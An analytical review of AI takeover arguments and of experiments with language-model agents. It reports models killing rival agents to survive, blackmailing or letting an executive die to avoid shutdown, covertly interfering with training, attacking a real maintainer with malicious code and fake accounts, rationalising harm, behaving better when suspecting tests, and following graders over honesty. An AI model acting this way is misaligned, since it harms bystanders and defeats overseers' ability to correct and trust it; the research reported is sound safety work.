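Yudkowsky's second reason is that companies would keep building AIs even if one had limited goals. If OpenAI made a system that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would continue. He concludes that only an international treaty could prevent companies from continuing.

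This argument's strength is that one ambitious superintelligence might be enough to kill everyone. A superintelligence with a limited goal would have no particular reason to stop people from building an ambitious one, unless the ambitious one threatened that goal. So its own restraint would not protect people from a more ambitious system built later.

But an AI can be useful without being open-ended. Yudkowsky argues that solving hard problems requires persistence. His example is the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn as part of its general search for winning moves. He thinks a version that let its opponent have a pawn or two would be no simpler to build. Yet Stockfish, though far better at chess than any human, searches only moves on the board and never tries to win by acquiring more computers. It is much less clear whether developers could keep a system that cures diseases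 or runs companies within similar limits, because its work would require it to plan in the wider world.

Grace thinks customers want an AI that can decide for itself how to reach an objective, but not one that causes expensive surprises. Employers often prefer people who follow rules predictably to those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to favour AIs that stop well short of maximising, although they would probably still be more ambitious than is good for society, because their customers would not bear all the damage they did.

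*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares in a way that bears on whether developers could build limited systems, though it doesn't discuss satisficers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces unpredictable motives, just as evolution did in humans. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could act only on genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think this makes an AI's motives much easier to predict, just as we can predict that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. If they are right, developers who reward restraint should usually get AIs that show restraint.

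Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that developers get only one try. They argue that AIs will pass through many stages between helplessness and the ability to take over the world, and that developers can find and correct excessive ambition along the way. Microsoft, for comparison, is hard to shut down today but could not conquer anyone. They add that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. They liken further suspicion to thinking that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office.

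Yudkowsky anticipates part of this reply by pointing out that a friend who seems to have no wish to rule the universe has never been offered it. An agent's behaviour reveals little about what it would do with options it has never had. This is a fair warning about an AI that suddenly gains effectively all power, but it doesn't justify ignoring good behaviour altogether. Employers learn something about a cashier's honesty from how he handles small sums, though less than they would by leaving the safe open. If ambition grows with ability, weaker systems should sometimes exceed the limits of their tasks when they get the chance.

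## What have experiments with present AI systems found?

Present AI systems sometimes exceed the limits of their tasks in ways that harm others. They have done so in staged scenarios and, in July 2026, against real people on the internet. The systems in these experiments are language models, which learn from human writing and are then trained to follow instructions and use software tools. None is a superintelligence, and few behave like an optimiser with a single goal. But researchers can create scenarios in which another agent obstructs a model's task or threatens its survival, and count how often the model harms that agent. They can then test whether changing the conditions changes the rate.

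### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models into a simulated world where agents live on energy. Moving uses two units, staying put uses one, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can collect energy, give it away, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explain these rules without telling the agent to survive.

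Agents often shared energy when it was plentiful. In the harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy in the world. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it immediately killed the other. In some trials, they told the agent in an added sentence that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they ordered agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that would soon kill them.

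| Model | Killed the other agent | Shared energy | Killed when told it was a game | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
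| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

These percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. With so few trials, a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o's two killing rates would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami also write that Gemini 2.5 Flash attacks only when told it is in a game, which contradicts their table.

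They conclude that some models have a genuine survival instinct, but the results in the last column don't fit that conclusion well. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed to stay alive in half its trials, but walked into the poison every time someone ordered it to. GPT-4.1 mini usually refused to enter the poison but never killed anyone. If these models had a steady drive to survive, it should have shown up in both tests.

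Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's lower killing rate in the "game" as a sign that its aggression was otherwise real, but role-play explains the lower rate at least as well. A model that has learned from human stories may do what a desperate character would do, and one extra sentence can change the story. Role-play can still hurt people if the model's actions have real effects. But if the model is role-playing, its killing rate depends heavily on how the situation is described, so the rate is a poor guide to what the model would do in another situation.

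### Blackmail and a life at stake

In 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of scenarios in which models acted as agents inside fictional companies. In some, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing a user. In the most extreme, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help.

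*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages reporting that systems from every major developer tested were sometimes willing to do serious harm, including, in extreme scenarios, taking actions that could lead to a death. The models' written reasoning suggested that they chose these actions deliberately, not because they misunderstood the situation. Anthropic knew of no similar case in real use at the time.

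This is evidence that a model can work out for itself that harming a person would help it achieve its goals, which is the kind of reasoning Omohundro predicted for his chess robot. It is much weaker evidence about how often models would do this in other situations, because the designers made a harmful act the obvious solution.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. They also describe a case outside testing, in which a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected an AI agent's contribution and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. One case cannot show how often agents do this, but it did involve a real person blocking an agent's task.

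### Protecting another model

An AI that protected another agent without being asked might have something like a preservation goal. Lynch and colleagues tested a related situation, in which a fictional AI company plans to remove the parts of a model's internal processing linked to introspection during training. The AI agent running the research finds records of its own earlier objection that the altered model could no longer say it withdrew its consent. The project's leader has overruled the agent and restricted what it may post.

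Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid their interference, which ranged from 2 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 for Claude Opus 4.6. Models interfered in 100 of the 240 runs and told the team about it in 88 of those.

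Many of these models, then, will act against instructions on behalf of another mind, at least in this scenario. But the scenario supplied much of the motive. The model read in the records that it had already objected, and it may have just stayed in character. Lynch and colleagues were also looking for failures, and they adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspecting a test does not obviously explain its behavior.

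Even if taken at face value, the result is mixed news for humans, because the models protected one faculty of another AI, not its existence, and did so by overriding people.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four leading models work as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, though two Claude models often refused to take part.

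The same model can also take opposite sides in the same scenario. Lynch and colleagues put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional company founder who was cheating his investors. In one run, it removed a suspicious payment from the records at his request. In another, it warned the investors after he had told it to stop. Such a model does not seem to give the welfare of outsiders a fixed weight from which we could predict its behaviour.

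### An attack on a real person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, giving them access to the open internet and switching off some safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one such test 122 times in July 2026 with several models. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), an agent took action against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

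The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which was supposed to break into a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise, and it may have sincerely believed they were. To check, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, returned to the point just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was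 a real person outside the test, then let the model continue. A simulator with no internet access made up the results of the model's actions, so nobody was at risk.

They also asked Mythos 5 directly about what it was doing. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it still attacked in every run they observed, even after all 16 edits. When they added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

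A direct prohibition cut the model's attack rate from 100% to 12%, while information about the victim made no difference. We would expect this from a system that gives far more weight to its instructions than to bystanders. Järviniemi and colleagues are concerned that the model ever attacked after such a plain warning. The result gives some support to Carlsmith's hope that rules can restrain an AI, though 12% is a high failure rate for a rule against attacking people. An AI that had taken over might also no longer accept anyone's prohibitions.

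The model's reasoning was also biased towards the answer that let it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than any other model they tested, and all the errors favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer, so lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured finishing the task.

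Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) reports that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Anthropic pointed out that Mythos 5 had run in the evaluation without the safeguards used with its generally available models. But it also said, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), that the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to cyber incidents.

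In an earlier set of incidents, which Anthropic assessed separately, Claude's behavior was more excusable because testers had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In AISI's replays, by contrast, the information available to Mythos 5 increasingly indicated that the victim was real.

### Why newer models attack less

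To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack an outsider to reach its target. They counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
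| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two models at 0%, Opus 5.5 mostly gave the reason that an attack would be wrong or outside its instructions, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into obstacles. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might get past them. OpenAI's rates did rise with each model, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

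Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often. Better training may explain this, but the newer models also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse otherwise, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is real.

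Another kind of suspicion could make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed it was attacking a real person, although its instructions did not allow the attack in either case.

These two suspicions bear on Matolcsi's proposal that an AI might spare people because it could be in a simulation. Models that suspect they are being tested tend to hold back, which supports the proposal. But Mythos 5 used the idea that its victim was simulated as an excuse to attack. An AI that doubted whether its world was real might behave well in case someone was watching, or it might decide that the people in it did not matter.

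### What training rewards

Gallow's proofs about random desires led him to call for empirical work on the desires that training produces. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did some of this work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. During this training, an automated grader scores the model's output. The researchers asked whether the model learns to do what its developers intend or whatever it believes the grader will reward.

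A model's ordinary behaviour cannot show whether it follows the grader or the developers, because the grader usually rewards what the developers intend. So Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each version of the model and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

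| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it predicted would score well. The grader's influence also grew on average across 14 coding tests, though more on some than on others. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the results changed much less during training.

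These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they may behave worse than the models OpenAI releases. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training would fix the problem. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets the same score as one that is honest for its own sake, so training can't favor the honest one.

They expect the tendency to grow because working out what the grader will reward scores well in many different training environments. This resembles instrumental convergence, except that the agent need not plan anything. In Bostrom's argument, an agent that already has a goal sees that resources would help with it. Here, training strengthens whatever habits earn reward, so a habit that earns reward in many environments is strengthened more often than one that earns it in a single kind of task.

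A superintelligence that treated people well only because a grader rewarded it would have no goal of preserving them, and its conduct could change once nobody was grading it. Højmark and colleagues warn that a system that wants reward for its own sake might try to seize control of the process that assigns it. But breaking a promise to finish a coding task is far less extreme than taking over the world, and the experiment measures only which authority the model follows, not how far it would go.

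### What the models stood to lose

In most of these experiments, the model had proportionally more to lose by sparing someone than a superintelligence would have after a takeover. The agents with 20 units of energy and no food had almost nothing else. Mythos 5 had already tried other approaches and failed, so leaving the maintainer alone probably meant failing its task. If a superintelligence with effectively all power spared humanity, it would probably lose less than a billionth of what it could otherwise have.

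High attack rates in these tests are therefore weak evidence that a small preservation goal would not protect people. An agent that kills to survive when resources are scarce may still share them when it has plenty. Masumori and Ikegami come closest to testing this. Their agents shared energy when there was enough for all of them, but even then GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes attacked. The results are more relevant to a takeover, when people would be in an AI's way and it might have to give up its goal to avoid hurting them.

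Present models also lack the consistency that the extinction argument assumes. GPT-5.5 helped a cheater in one run and exposed him in another. A superintelligence that pursued its goals more consistently could be more dangerous if it were indifferent to other agents, because it would lack the hesitation that now stops many attacks. It could be less dangerous if it cared about them even slightly, because it would keep caring throughout a difficult task.

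Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away energy it needed to stay alive, as we would expect if, as Christiano argues, AIs pick up some kindness from human writing. This suggests that some present models are not completely indifferent to others. But their concern for others depends on the setting. When asked, Mythos 5 could say that its attack would hurt a real person, but in the runs where it attacked, it often did not consider the harm. Across the models in AISI's replays, explicit reasoning about real-world harm appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack. A superintelligence's slight care for people would protect them only if that care affected its plans while it was working on something else.
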